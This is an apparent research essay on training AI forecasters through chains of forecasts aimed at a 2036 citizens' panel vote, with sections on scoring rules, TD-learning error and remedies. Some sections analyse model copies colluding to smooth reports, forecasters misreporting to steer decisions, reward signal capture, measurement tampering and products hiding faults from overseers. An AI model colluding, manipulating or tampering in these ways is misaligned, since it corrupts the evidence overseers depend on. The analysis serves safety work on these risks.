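The obvious precaution is to keep the forecasts away from the panel and from later forecasters. The archive can still pass on the evidence, because the law of iterated expectations requires the later forecaster to know what the earlier one knew, not what it reported. But secrecy limits how the forecasts can be used. If a developer uses the 2026 forecast to make a decision that year, other people will notice. Even secret forecasts can influence the vote if the model acts in the world between one December and the next. Arun suggests using the model only for forecasts, but concedes that this would make it much less useful when there are long gaps between them.

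Changing the scoring rule helps only in some cases. For a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the best report as close to honest as one likes, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But to hold the error to one percentage point when λ could be as high as 0.5, the rule has to penalize a small mistake about 65 times as heavily near a probability of two thirds as near one half. A model trained on it might learn very little about the most uncertain questions. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no scoring rule can keep the best report arbitrarily close to honest with three or more outcomes, so adding "no verdict by the end of 2036" as a third answer rules out this remedy.

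A more promising approach is to change what the model optimizes. If it chooses the best report while treating the outcome as fixed, and repeats this as people react, it can settle on an honest forecast without favoring those that are easiest to score well on. If there are several honest forecasts, the one it reaches depends on where it started. Oesterheld and colleagues find a similar effect in their model of prediction markets, where the price ends up close to an honest forecast if each trader is small.

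Forecasts mostly affect events through how people respond to them, so one way to deal with this influence is to ask for a separate forecast conditional on each possible response. But the forecaster may then try to influence which response people choose. Hudson gives an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). One policy has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%, and an official will adopt whichever the forecaster says is more likely to succeed. Under the log score, an honest forecaster gets the first policy adopted and expects a score of −0.69. If it claims that the first policy has only a 20% chance, the official adopts the second, whose outcome is more predictable, and the forecaster expects a better score of −0.56.

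Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more forecasters and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others. The payments always add up to zero. Steering the official towards the predictable policy raises everyone's score equally, so nobody gains by it. Suppose the official also goes by the most favourable forecast for each policy. If one forecaster rates the first policy at 20% and the other honestly says 50%, the official still adopts the first policy, and the liar expects to lose 0.22 to its rival. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the official takes the best action and all forecasts about that action are honest.

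The main theorem assumes all forecasters know the true probabilities, and the supporting experiments use a toy environment. In those experiments, models trained on the difference in scores didn't learn to manipulate the choice, and models that had already learned to manipulate it unlearned this faster than when the incentive was simply removed.

The subtraction can also help with a plain forecast of the vote. If two models both forecast 0.60 and the public responds to their average, a model that raises its forecast to 0.70 raises the average by only 0.05. As long as the public follows the forecasts only partway, the probability rises by less than 0.05. It therefore stays closer to the honest rival's 0.60 than to 0.70, and the model that exaggerated loses to its rival.

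### Copies that cooperate

Copies of one model might cooperate when ten strangers wouldn't. The 2027 copy could keep its forecast close to the 2026 copy's to raise that copy's score, and expect the 2028 copy to do the same for it. They needn't communicate, because each can work out what a copy of itself would do, and the archive may show what earlier copies did.

The anchor prevents such copies from agreeing on an arbitrary number without a penalty, because the last copy is scored against the panel's vote. The copies can still smooth their reports. If every copy tries to minimize the group's total penalty, each will choose the same reports as a single model rewarded for the whole chain, and the total falls from 0.24 to 0.07 as before. Rewarding each copy only on its own link doesn't remove this incentive, because each copy also acts to increase the others' rewards.

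Arun suggests that a model might collude with its future instances to make rewards easier to get, but is unsure how serious this would be. It seems hard for a model to shape the world much by answering the same question repeatedly, though it has more scope to do so if many people act on its answers. That difficulty doesn't prevent smoothing, which requires no influence on the world.

The developer can make cooperation harder by hiding the earlier forecasts, though a copy may be able to reconstruct them from the archive. Taking some targets from a crowd or an early panel works better, because people have no reason to help the model. Hudson's subtraction removes the gain from cooperating when copies compete on the same date, since their scores add up to zero however they answer. It doesn't remove the gain for copies on different dates, unless the developer can also score them against each other.

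### Guessing what others will guess

A crowd causes problems of its own, even if all its members are rational and none can influence the others. Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. Sensible entrants pick the faces they expect others to pick, knowing that the others are doing the same. *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) analyses what happens to private information in such a contest.

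Their calculation also applies to a chain in which a new crowd each December forecasts the share of panel members who will vote "wrong". Each forecaster's target is the next crowd's average, and the last crowd's target is the actual share. Everyone has seen a public poll that points to 50%, and each forecaster also has a private survey. The true share will be 70%, and the surveys scatter around it with independent errors. The poll has precision α and each survey has precision β, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error.

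A forecaster whose survey says x should believe the share will be

(α × 50% + β × x)/(α + β).

The survey errors cancel across a large crowd, so with equal precisions the average belief is 60%. That is what the last crowd reports.

A forecaster in the previous crowd has to predict that average. If their own survey says 70%, their best estimate of the true share is 60%. They therefore expect the next crowd's surveys to centre on 60% and its average belief to be 55%, halfway between those surveys and the poll's 50%. Forecasting 55% gets the best expected score, even though the forecaster believes the true share is 60%. The poll gets more weight in predicting the average than in estimating the true share because everyone has seen it, so even its error helps to predict what others will say, unlike the error in the forecaster's own survey.

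Each extra round repeats the loss. After n rounds the weight on the truth is

(β/(α + β))<sup>n</sup>,

and the rest is on the public poll.

| Crowd | Rounds n | Weight on the truth, equal precisions | Average forecast | Weight on the truth, surveys three times as precise | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 1 | 50% | 60.0% | 75% | 65.0% |
| 2034 | 2 | 25% | 55.0% | 56% | 61.3% |
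| 2031 | 5 | 3% | 50.6% | 24% | 54.7% |
| 2026 | 10 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 6% | 51.1% |

The members of the 2026 crowd together have enough evidence to put the share at almost exactly 70%, but their forecast repeats what is already in the newspapers. The law of iterated expectations holds for public information and for any one person who remembers what they knew, but it generally fails for the average belief of people who know different things.

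Market prices reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Allen and colleagues also model a market in which each trader buys, sells one period later and leaves. Traders can infer some of what earlier traders knew from past prices, so on average the price is closer to the truth than the formula implies. But until the last trading date, it is still further from the truth than the traders' own average belief. It moves toward the truth slowly, so an outside observer would see a steady drift in one direction. If the traders are very averse to risk, they hardly trade on their evidence, so prices reveal almost nothing and the formula holds again.

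A chain avoids this problem if forecasters pass on their evidence instead of their average opinion. Once the 2026 crowd puts its surveys in the archive, every later forecaster has the evidence that every earlier one had. No private evidence is then left to discount, and each forecast can equal the expected value of the next. A single line of models that reads a common archive meets this condition fairly well. The condition would be harder to meet with models from competing companies, each trained on data the others can't see, or with human forecasters who make a living from what they know.

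### When the next trader may be missing

In Dow and Gorton's model, traders who must sell before a distant event may not act on good news, because the next informed trader may not arrive before they have to sell. Dow and Gorton use the term "arbitrage chain" for a succession of informed traders that extends to the event.

Scored forecasters can't abstain, but they shade their reports for the same reason. Suppose a confidential document raises the probability of a "wrong" vote from 0.50 to 0.70, and each year there is an 80% chance that the next forecaster gets to see it. Forecasters who haven't seen it report 0.50, and once one forecaster misses it, so do all later ones. The 2035 forecaster is scored against the vote itself, so it reports 0.70 if it has the document. A 2034 forecaster with the document is scored against the 2035 report, which it expects to average 0.66, so it reports 0.66.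 The 2026 forecaster is nine handovers from 2035, and its best report is 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.8<sup>9</sup>, or about 0.53. That report leaves out almost all of the document's effect, even though the 2026 forecaster had the document and each handover was more likely than not to succeed.

Real traders may not even reason this far. In the laboratory markets of *Price Bubbles Sans Dividend Anchors*, investors who were going to leave early tended to form expectations by reasoning forwards instead of working back from the dividends.

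Keeping some forecasters in until the end helps limit the bias towards public information. Allen and colleagues compare their short-lived traders with traders who stay for both dates of a two-date market. When prices are too noisy to learn from, the expected price with long-lived traders is the same on both dates, so the earlier price is no more biased than the later one. The organiser of a crowd could imitate this by holding back part of every forecaster's prize until the panel votes. Many won't wait ten years for some of their money, but even a few who will could give the others someone to rely on.

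### Who controls the score in 2036

All these remedies assume that the final score will reflect the panel's decision. But the 2035 forecaster's score depends on the verdict that the scorer records, even if the panel decided otherwise. Suppose the honest probability of a "wrong" vote is 0.70, and there is a 20% chance that whoever runs the process in 2036 will record "not wrong" regardless of the vote. The best report is then 0.8 × 0.70, or 0.56. The 2034 forecaster foresees this and also reports 0.56, as does every earlier forecaster back to 2026. If the interference were equally likely to favor either verdict, the best report would be 0.66.

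This distortion is harder to spot than smoothing because every forecast in the chain is correct. The probability that the record will read "wrong" really is 0.56. The revisions from year to year are unpredictable, and the links score well. Longer training only makes the model better at forecasting the wrong target.

Interference could come from governments or companies as well as from AI systems. A government that dislikes the likely verdict could choose the panel members itself instead of having them drawn at random, or reword the question a month before the vote. A company that buys the developer in 2033 could rewrite the scoring code to suit its customers.

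Arun distinguishes two dangers from AI systems. In reward signal capture, the systems take over calculating and delivering the reward. In measurement tampering, people still hand out the reward, but they rely on false evidence. The classic example of tampering is a thief who steals a diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the security camera.

A forecaster can also exploit a weak measurement without tampering with it. In Arun's example, a developer asks which method of auditing AI systems for hidden aims will work best, and measures success on test models that researchers have deliberately given such aims. The forecaster is rewarded for naming the method that does well on the test models, even if that method would miss real hidden aims. Something similar could happen if the developer asked which version of the practice the panel would accept. The forecaster would do best by naming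 the version that looks most acceptable in the briefing papers, even one that members would condemn if they saw it firsthand.

The pressure grows if the developer trains another system to raise the forecast, for example by rewarding a product whenever the chain gives a higher probability that the panel will approve of it. The product can earn that reward by becoming less objectionable or by getting better at hiding its faults from a panel in 2036. An accurate forecaster would raise its probability in either case. Arun therefore advises against using recursive forecasts as a training target, and expects the answers to be much less reliable when developers do so.

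Ending the chain before any takeover protects against capture only if it ends early enough. If the final measurement comes just before a takeover, rewards handed out just afterwards would still influence the last forecaster. Arun suggests a margin at least as long as the period over which future rewards influence the model, so a month or more if that period is a month. The period may lengthen as developers train models on longer tasks, and the margin would have to grow with it. In the panel's case, a developer with doubts about 2034 could end the chain with a smaller panel in 2031, but the chain would then be forecasting the verdict of a different group of people.

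Even that may not be enough if the model wants to please future AI systems for other reasons, and so gives the answers they would want on questions that resolve before any takeover. Arun expects training to discourage this, since such answers lose reward in the meantime, but thinks some of this behavior could survive. He also suggests shaping models so that only reward given under human oversight counts as reward to them, but doubts anyone can do this precisely.

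The developer can guard against human interference by dividing control among several bodies. If a single body records the verdict and has a 10% chance of falsely recording "not wrong", the best forecast drops from 0.70 to 0.63. If three bodies each have that 10% chance and at least two must agree, the chance of a false record falls to 2.8% and the best forecast is 0.68. This calculation assumes that the three bodies fail independently, so three universities that all take the count from the same ministry would be no safer than one.

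## How errors add up from link to link

The 2026 forecast could be wrong even if a developer protects the vote from interference, keeps the forecasts private and rewards each forecaster only on its own link. Training pulls that forecast towards later forecasts that have errors of their own. The size of its error depends on how the errors at the ten links combine.

### The error in the first forecast

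Let p<sub>t</sub> be the model's forecast in December of year t, let Y be the vote, and let F<sub>2026</sub> be the correct forecast given what the model knew in December 2026. Then

p<sub>2026</sub> − F<sub>2026</sub> = E[p<sub>2026</sub> − p<sub>2027</sub>] + E[p<sub>2027</sub> − p<sub>2028</sub>] + … + E[p<sub>2035</sub> − Y],

where E is the average over everything that might happen after that date, given the same knowledge. Each forecast from 2027 to 2035 appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. That leaves p<sub>2026</sub> − E[Y], and E[Y] is F<sub>2026</sub>. The formula holds however the model arrives at its forecasts. Each term on the right is the expected error at one link, meaning the amount by which a forecast overshoots its target on average.

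In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026), Xu, Srivastava and colleagues derive the same sum for programs that estimate future reward. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016) used a similar sum to relate the loss from a poor strategy to errors at single steps.

Suppose every forecast in the panel chain is 1.5 percentage points higher than the average of its target. The ten errors add up to 15 points, so the model's 2026 forecast is 0.75 when the correct forecast is 0.60. This adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the forecast's expected Brier score against the vote, raising it from 0.24 to 0.2625.

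These errors barely change the link scores. An error of 1.5 points adds 0.000225 to a link's expected penalty, which is already about 0.024 because of the year's news, so the penalty rises by less than 1%. The total over all ten links rises by only a tenth of the damage to the first forecast. Xu and colleagues warn that a small training loss doesn't guarantee accurate estimates.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, observed this in an artificial task called a combination lock. The lock has hundreds or thousands of states in a fixed order. In each state, one of two actions moves the program to the next state and the other sends it back to the start. The program loses one point per step until it reaches the end, and it has to learn to predict the total it will still lose. One version used its estimate one step ahead as the target, and another used its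 estimate 64 steps ahead. Both matched their targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true totals. Its errors were also larger in states further from the end. A bigger model or slower learning helped little or not at all.

In a similar test by Xu and colleagues, the error of one-step learning grew about a thousandfold as the lock lengthened from 512 states to 4,096. The number of steps grew only eightfold, so the errors at individual steps must have grown too. Error can't grow that much in the panel chain, which has ten links and forecasts limited to the range from 0 to 1. But the result suggests that the error per link may not stay the same when a developer lengthens a chain.

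### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Errors in different directions partly cancel. The model might overrate the effect of an election in 2028 and underrate the effect of younger voters in 2031. If each of ten links has an independent, lasting error of typically 2 points, the total error is typically 2 × √10, or about 6.3 points, which adds 0.004 to the expected Brier score. Ten errors of 2 points in the same direction would total 20 points and add 0.04.

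Xu and colleagues find the same two rates in their setting. The total error grows with the square root of the number of steps if the errors are independent, and in proportion to the number of steps if they all have the same sign. They add that the total can grow even more slowly than the square root if an error in one direction tends to be followed by an opposite error at a later step.

Ordinary hedging can produce errors that all have the same sign. Suppose the model moves each forecast 5% of the way from its target's average towards 50%. If the forecast without hedging would be 0.80, hedging at one link lowers it by 1.5 points. After ten links, the distance from 50% has shrunk from 30 points to 30 × 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 18 points, so the first forecast, made in 2026, is 0.68, which is 12 points too low.

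Fresh random noise in a later forecast doesn't enter the sum, because its average is zero. It can still push the model the wrong way on a single question. Murphy found a typical spread of 9.4 points between runs of one agent. With a learning rate of 0.1, a later forecast that is too high by that amount raises the earlier forecast by 0.94 points. On the next question, the noise is equally likely to push up or down. Over 400 questions, the average noise in the targets is typically 9.4/√400, or about half a point.

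An error that every question shares doesn't shrink like this. If the later forecasts are also 2 points too high on all 400 questions, their average error will still be close to 2 points, and adding more questions of the same kind won't reduce it. Training will teach the model to make the same 2-point error.

Real news can cause similar trouble when it affects many questions at once. If a scandal in 2027 raises the forecasts on 400 questions about the same industry, all the 2026 forecasts will look too low, though they may have been reasonable. The developer has in effect seen one surprise rather than 400, so training on that year alone would make the model too ready to expect condemnation. The developer can correct for this by training on questions whose news has little in common, or on several years.

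### Errors that enter once

Arun distinguishes errors that affect only the final prediction from errors that affect every step. Suppose the 2035 model forecasts 0.70 when the correct forecast is 0.60, because it overestimates how readily citizens' panels condemn things. If each earlier model correctly predicts the next one's forecast, they all forecast 0.70 too. The first nine terms of the sum are then zero and the last is ten points. With 120 monthly links, 119 terms would be zero and the total would still be ten points.

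This requires the model to understand that its later versions will have a reason to give their best answers. If it doubts this, each link can add a new error. For example, suppose the honest forecast is 0.60 and no forecaster wants to inflate its report, but each believes that all its successors will add 2 points to theirs. The 2035 forecaster has no successor and reports 0.60. The 2034 forecaster expects its successor to report 0.62, so it reports 0.62. The 2033 forecaster expects its successor to start from 0.62 and add 2 points, so it reports 0.64. By the same reasoning, the 2026 forecaster reports 0.78, which is 18 points too high.

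Arun says in one place that a bias towards optimism compounds down the chain, and in another that a model biased towards predicting an optimistic outcome would factor the bias in once. Both can be true, depending on the bias. If the model is biased only towards an optimistic last forecast, it adds the bias there, and the earlier forecasts pass it along. If it is biased towards high numbers in general, it raises every forecast, on top of the increase it predicts in the next one.

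### How a liking for high numbers grows

In a footnote, Arun states that this second bias grows linearly if the model expects a Brier score and exponentially if it expects a log score. To derive this, suppose the model's objective for a report p is its expected score plus b × p, where b is the weight it gives to high numbers, and let q be the average of the target.

Under the Brier score, the model maximizes bp − (p − q)² by reporting p = q + b/2. The last forecaster therefore adds b/2 to the honest forecast. The one before it expects that addition and adds another b/2, so after k links the total bias is k × b/2.

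Under the log score, the model maximizes

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) + bp.

Setting the slope to zero gives

p − q = b p(1 − p).

The shift in probability is largest near 50% and almost disappears near 0% and 100%. Each link multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by roughly e<sup>b</sup>, so after k links the odds are about e<sup>kb</sup> times the honest odds.

The table gives the 2026 forecast after ten links with b = 0.04, assuming that no news is expected.

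| Honest forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Under the log score, the odds grow exponentially with the number of links, but the error in the probability is smaller than under the Brier score, where it grows linearly. Since p(1 − p) is never more than one quarter, each link adds at most b/4 to the probability under the log score, compared with b/2 under the Brier score. Over 120 links, an honest forecast of 0.10 would become 0.93 under the log score and reach 1 under the Brier score, so a chain of that length would be unreliable under either rule.

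News further reduces the bias under the log score, because honest forecasts tend to move towards 0 or 1 as the vote approaches, and the shift is small near those values. If the news arrives evenly, the bias for a forecast that starts at 0.10 is about 2 points instead of 4. The comparison with the Brier score also depends on the size of the reward. Doubling the Brier penalty would halve the bias under that score, and the two rules would then add the same amount of bias at a probability of 50%.

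### Whether training removes the bias

Arun expects training to work against these errors. A biased forecast won't match the next one, and training penalizes the mismatch. The outcome depends on how strong the bias was at the start and how efficient the training is.

This is mostly right for a bias toward high numbers. If the honest forecast is 0.60 and each link adds 2 points, the model forecasts 0.80 in 2026, 0.78 in 2027 and 0.62 in 2035. Across many questions, its forecasts fall by an average of 2 points a year, which an honest forecaster's would not do. Nine of the ten links compare two forecasts, so training on them can remove 18 of the 20 points before the vote. It can't remove all 18 at once, because only two links have closed by December 2028 and the model would have to generalize from those to the later ones.

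Link scores can't correct a bias that every forecast shares. Suppose the model's forecasts are always ten points too high. It gives 0.70 when the unbiased forecast is 0.60, and if news then raises the unbiased forecast to 0.75, it gives 0.85. Both forecasts rise by 15 points, so the bias doesn't affect the change. On average, the first nine links show no error from the bias, and all of it appears at the last link, when the panel votes.

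Training can even spread such an error to a correct forecast, because that forecast looks too low when compared with an inflated target. Raising it toward the target improves the link score but makes the forecast less accurate.

A theoretical result points to the same weakness. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) splits the error of TD learning into a constant shift of all estimates and everything else. Its bound on the second part stays finite as the discount rate approaches 1, but the bound doesn't cover the constant shift. In the panel chain, the model can learn from comparisons between forecasts that one situation is more likely than another to end in a "wrong" vote, but only verdicts can correct the overall level of its forecasts.

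Once verdicts arrive, the correction has to travel back through the chain. A program might store a separate forecast for each of ten Decembers, with every forecast ten points too high, and train on a large set of finished chains. With the simplest TD rule and a learning rate of 0.1, the error in the last forecast would halve after seven passes through the data. The error in the first would take nearly a hundred passes, because corrections reach it only through the nine later forecasts. A language model uses the same weights for every date, so training that corrects an overestimate of how often panels condemn might lower all ten forecasts together. Or it might lower only the forecasts made a year before a vote.

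The developer can get some verdicts without waiting until 2036. A reader of Arun's post suggests using a model trained only on older text and asking it about events that have happened since. At each step the model would see information only up to a simulated date. The answers are already known, so the developer could run whole chains right away and correct the last link of each. But such chains would cover only the few years since the text was collected. They could correct a general tendency to give high numbers, but they would reveal a misunderstanding of citizens' panels only if some questions were about panels.

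### The classic bound

A model with limited capacity will have some error even after unlimited training. The best-known result on how TD learning adds to this error is in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997). The result is for a linear model, which multiplies each feature in a fixed list by a weight and adds up the results. For the panel's verdict, the features might be the latest poll, the number of countries that ban the practice, and the average age of voters. Even the best weights leave some error, because no weighted sum of these features captures everything that matters.

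Let ε be that smallest possible error, measured as a root mean square in which common situations count for more than rare ones. Let e be the error that remains when TD learning has settled down, and γ the discount rate. The simplest TD rule trains each estimate on the next one, so it inherits at most γe from the target and adds at most ε of its own. This gives e ≤ ε + γe, and therefore

e ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

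Their theorem covers a whole family of methods, with a setting λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the method is the simplest TD rule, and at λ = 1 it learns from the full outcome. The general bound is

e ≤ ε (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ).

At λ = 1 the fraction equals 1, so the method reaches the best possible fit. At λ = 0 the bound grows with the horizon, because a discount rate closer to 1 lets in errors from more distant steps. The article also gives a tighter bound, credited to V. Papavassiliou, which is ε/√(1 − γ²) for λ = 0. The table shows both bounds for a model whose best possible error is 3 points.

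| Discount rate γ | Approximate horizon in steps | Original bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 points | 6.9 points |
| 0.99 | 100 | 300 points | 21 points |
| 1 | no limit | none | none |

A bound of 300 points on the error in a probability is uninformative, because the error can't exceed 100 points. Strictly speaking, neither bound covers the panel chain, because it has γ = 1, although it ends after ten links. The bound is also a worst case, and actual errors can be much smaller. But they can also be large. In *A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning*, Bertsekas (1995) constructed a process that also ends, in which the fit was best at λ = 1 and got worse as λ approached 0, in some cases becoming very poor.

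The theorem has other conditions that a language model in a panel chain would break:

- The model must be linear. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give an example of a nonlinear model whose estimates grow without limit under TD learning. They call it somewhat contrived and leave open whether neural networks can fail in the same way.
- The training data must come from following the process itself, so that each situation appears as often as it naturally occurs. With other frequencies, even a linear model can fail to settle down. Until 2036, a developer would have plenty of early Decembers to train on and few or no late ones.
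- The process must run forever and keep returning to every situation. The panel votes once. The authors say that their ideas extend to processes that end, and refer to a separate book for the details.
- The learning rate must shrink over time, slowly enough for the model to keep learning but fast enough for the noise to die out.

In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, the conference version, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy take the bound as a strong hint that higher values of λ give more accurate estimates. They also note many reports that learning is faster with lower values, which is part of the bias-variance tradeoff a developer must settle when training on the chain.

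Using γ = 0.9 in the panel chain would reduce the accumulated error only by reducing the forecast even more. Each of the nine links between forecasts would shrink it by a tenth, so an honest forecast of 0.60 in 2035 would correspond to 0.60 × 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or 0.23, in 2026. If each link still had an error of 1.5 points, the discounted sum would be 9.8 points instead of 15. To recover a probability, the developer would have to divide by 0.9<sup>9</sup>, which would turn the 9.8 points into 25.

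### Long chains and short ones

Fewer links leave fewer places for errors to enter, but the developer waits longer for the first score. The table assumes the error per link doesn't depend on the link's length.

| Links over ten years | Wait for the first score | Errors of 1.5 points, all upwards | Independent errors, typically 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 1.5 points | 2.0 points |
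| 2 | 5 years | 3.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 2 years | 7.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 1 year | 15 points | 6.3 points |
| 120 | 1 month | forecast reaches 1 | 21.9 points |

Whether shorter links do this much harm depends on where the errors come from. If a model overstates every report by the same amount, doubling the number of links doubles the total bias. But if it fails to account for a slow change in public opinion of 1.5 points a year, the total error over ten years is 15 points, whether the chain has a single ten-year link, ten yearly links with errors of 1.5 points each, or 120 monthly links with errors of 0.125 points each. In that case, shorter links let the developer notice the drift sooner.

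Detecting this drift takes a lot of data. To keep the first forecast within 5 points of the honest one, the average error must stay below 0.5 points per yearly link, or about 0.04 points per monthly link. If the news on different questions is unrelated, and a typical honest forecast moves as much as one that starts at 0.60, a drift of that size reaches twice its standard error only after about 3,800 yearly comparisons or 46,000 monthly ones. Either way, the developer has to follow about 3,800 questions for a year, so monthly links give no more information about the total drift. As before, the forecasts can show no drift and still all share a large error.

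A short-sighted model like Requiem needs monthly links for its reward, but the developer could separately compare forecasts made several years apart. A 1.5-point upward error at each of five yearly links would then appear as an average fall of 7.5 points, though five years of news would also make each comparison noisier.

In reinforcement learning, longer steps can introduce their own bias when a program learns from a recording of somebody else's actions, because each extra step may include a mistake the program wouldn't have made. Xu and colleagues therefore extend a target past a recorded action only if the program rates that action at least as highly as the alternatives it would consider. In their tests, 77% of the targets covered only one step. A model that only forecasts a vote takes no actions, so skipping from the 2026 forecast to the 2031 one doesn't create this problem.

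An early panel can shorten the chain without a ten-year wait. Suppose a small panel deliberates in 2031, and people convert its vote into a probability for 2036. That probability replaces the model's own 2031 forecast as the target, which leaves five links back to December 2026. If each link adds 1.5 points and the conversion is 4 points too high, the 2026 forecast is 11.5 points too high instead of 15. The panel helps in this example if the conversion is less than 7.5 points too high, which is what the last five links would have added.

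## Training a model on the chain when the verdict is years away

The developer can use link scores to train the model as well as to grade it. Each forecast needs a training target, which for the 2026 forecast could be the 2027 forecast, the vote in 2036, or a mixture of later forecasts and the vote. If every later forecast were unbiased, all these targets would have the same average, and the honest report would score best against any of them. In practice, the targets differ in noise, bias and waiting time.

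### Later forecasts, outcomes and mixtures

Suppose a developer wants to learn the right forecast for a class of similar questions, and it is close to 50%. Each outcome is 0 or 1, so its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A next forecast that typically moves 5 points, about as much as an honest forecast moves in a month, has a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025. But suppose the next forecasts are also 2 points too high on average.

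Averaging over N unrelated questions divides the variance by N and leaves the bias as it was. The expected squared error is therefore 0.25/N with outcomes and 0.0025/N + 0.02² with next forecasts. The two are equal when

N = (0.25 − 0.0025)/0.0004 ≈ 620.

The next forecasts give a better estimate than the outcomes until about 620 questions have resolved, after which the outcomes are better. The best mixture of the two does at least as well as either alone. It gives the outcomes a weight of N/(N + 619), where N is the number of resolved questions, so the weight rises as more questions resolve.

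| Similar questions | Typical error, outcomes | Typical error, next forecasts | Typical error, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 2.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 620 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points | 0.7 points |

The crossover depends mostly on the bias, falling from about 2,500 questions for a bias of 1 point to about 100 for 5 points. A developer won't know the bias in advance, and nobody has hundreds of comparable panel verdicts, so the choice for the panel chain is partly a guess.

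Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, found a similar crossover in a simulation. They imagined a question asked in December about a SpaceX flight, with an important test in February and the outcome in March. They simulated repetitions of this question and compared three estimates of the true December probability: the average December market price, the average February price and the share of successful flights. The December price was best with few repetitions, and the share of successful flights was best with many. In some settings the February price was best in between, particularly when traders misjudged the chance that the test would succeed, because that error no longer affects the price once the test has happened. This is a good argument for using a later forecast as a target, though Lee and colleagues chose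 the settings to illustrate the tradeoff and didn't estimate them from real markets.

They extend the argument to a model's own later forecast. Asking the model again on the same date adds nothing, but its forecast two months later reflects two more months of news. They suggest using these later forecasts as training targets even for questions with no strict resolution, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English education. They didn't test this, and a chain on such a question would have no anchor to correct the later model's bias.

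Reinforcement learning has a standard mixture called the λ-return, which uses the same setting λ as the bound of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. If n links remain between the forecast in year t and the vote Y, the target is

G<sub>t</sub> = (1 − λ)[p<sub>t+1</sub> + λp<sub>t+2</sub> + … + λ<sup>n−2</sup>p<sub>t+n−1</sub>] + λ<sup>n−1</sup>Y.

Each later forecast gets λ times the weight of the one before it, and the vote gets the remaining weight. The table applies the formula to the 2026 forecast. It assumes that the news arrives evenly and that the honest forecast starts at 0.60. The last column also assumes that every forecast ends up 1.5 points above the average of its target.

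| λ | Weight on the 2027 forecast | Weight on the vote | Typical noise in the target | Bias in the 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.2% | 18 points | 8.3 points |
| 0.9 | 10% | 39% | 33 points | 2.9 points |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 49 points | 1.5 points |

The complete λ-return can't be computed until the panel votes, but the developer can start training earlier by giving all the remaining weight to the latest forecast. If λ is 0.9 and the forecasts from 2026 to 2029 are 0.60, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.80, the target for the 2026 forecast is 0.70 in December 2027. In December 2028 it becomes 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.66, and in December 2029 it becomes about 0.78. After the vote, the developer uses the complete λ-return as the target.

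### Getting the verdict back to the first forecast

The simplest TD rule carries the verdict back by only one forecast per pass through the record. The table shows how far ten separately stored forecasts move in one pass if all start at 0.50, the panel votes "wrong", and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Method | 2035 | 2034 | 2030 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD, earliest link first | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
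| One-step TD, latest link first | 0.550 | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Eligibility traces, λ = 0.9 | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.530 | 0.519 |
| Outcome-only training | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

Working backwards from the vote carries information about the result to the 2026 forecast in a single pass, but each link passes on only a tenth of what it receives. If every forecast started with the same error, halving the error in the 2026 forecast would take nearly 90 passes, compared with nearly 100 when working forwards. Backward replay solves the problem only when each update closes most of the gap between a forecast and its target.

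With eligibility traces, the program keeps a record of the earlier forecasts and adjusts all of them at once when a new prediction error appears. The latest forecast gets the full adjustment, the one before it λ times as much, the one before that λ² times as much, and so on. The method works better with small updates. If the forecasts are held fixed, the adjustments add up to the same change as training on the λ-return. A language model developer can get the same effect more easily by calculating the λ-returns backwards from the vote and training all ten forecasts on them.

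Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *RUDDER*, claim that TD learning corrects its bias exponentially slowly as the reward is delayed. The second row of the table shows why, because each extra link makes the first correction ten times smaller. The number of passes needed to halve the error grows much more slowly, roughly in proportion to the number of links. They instead train a network to predict the final result from the whole sequence of events, and give the reward at the steps where that prediction changes. They report that this method learned exponentially faster than TD with traces on artificial tasks with delayed rewards. But the network has to learn from finished sequences, so before 2036 it could be used on the panel chain only if it were trained on sequences from other questions.

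*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) proves that, once TD has finished learning from a fixed set of records, its advantage over averaging outcomes depends on how often paths from different starting points pass through the same later situations. The advantage can be very large or nonexistent. Suppose the developer has 20 finished chains about a new kind of practice, and in every one a national inquiry condemned the practice before the panel met. Another 400 chains about other practices also included such a condemnation. Averaging the 20 outcomes gives a typical error of about 11 percentage points if the verdicts split about evenly. TD can use all 420 outcomes to estimate what follows a condemnation, which reduces the error to about 2.4 points. This helps only if panels treat the new practice like the others once an inquiry has condemned it.

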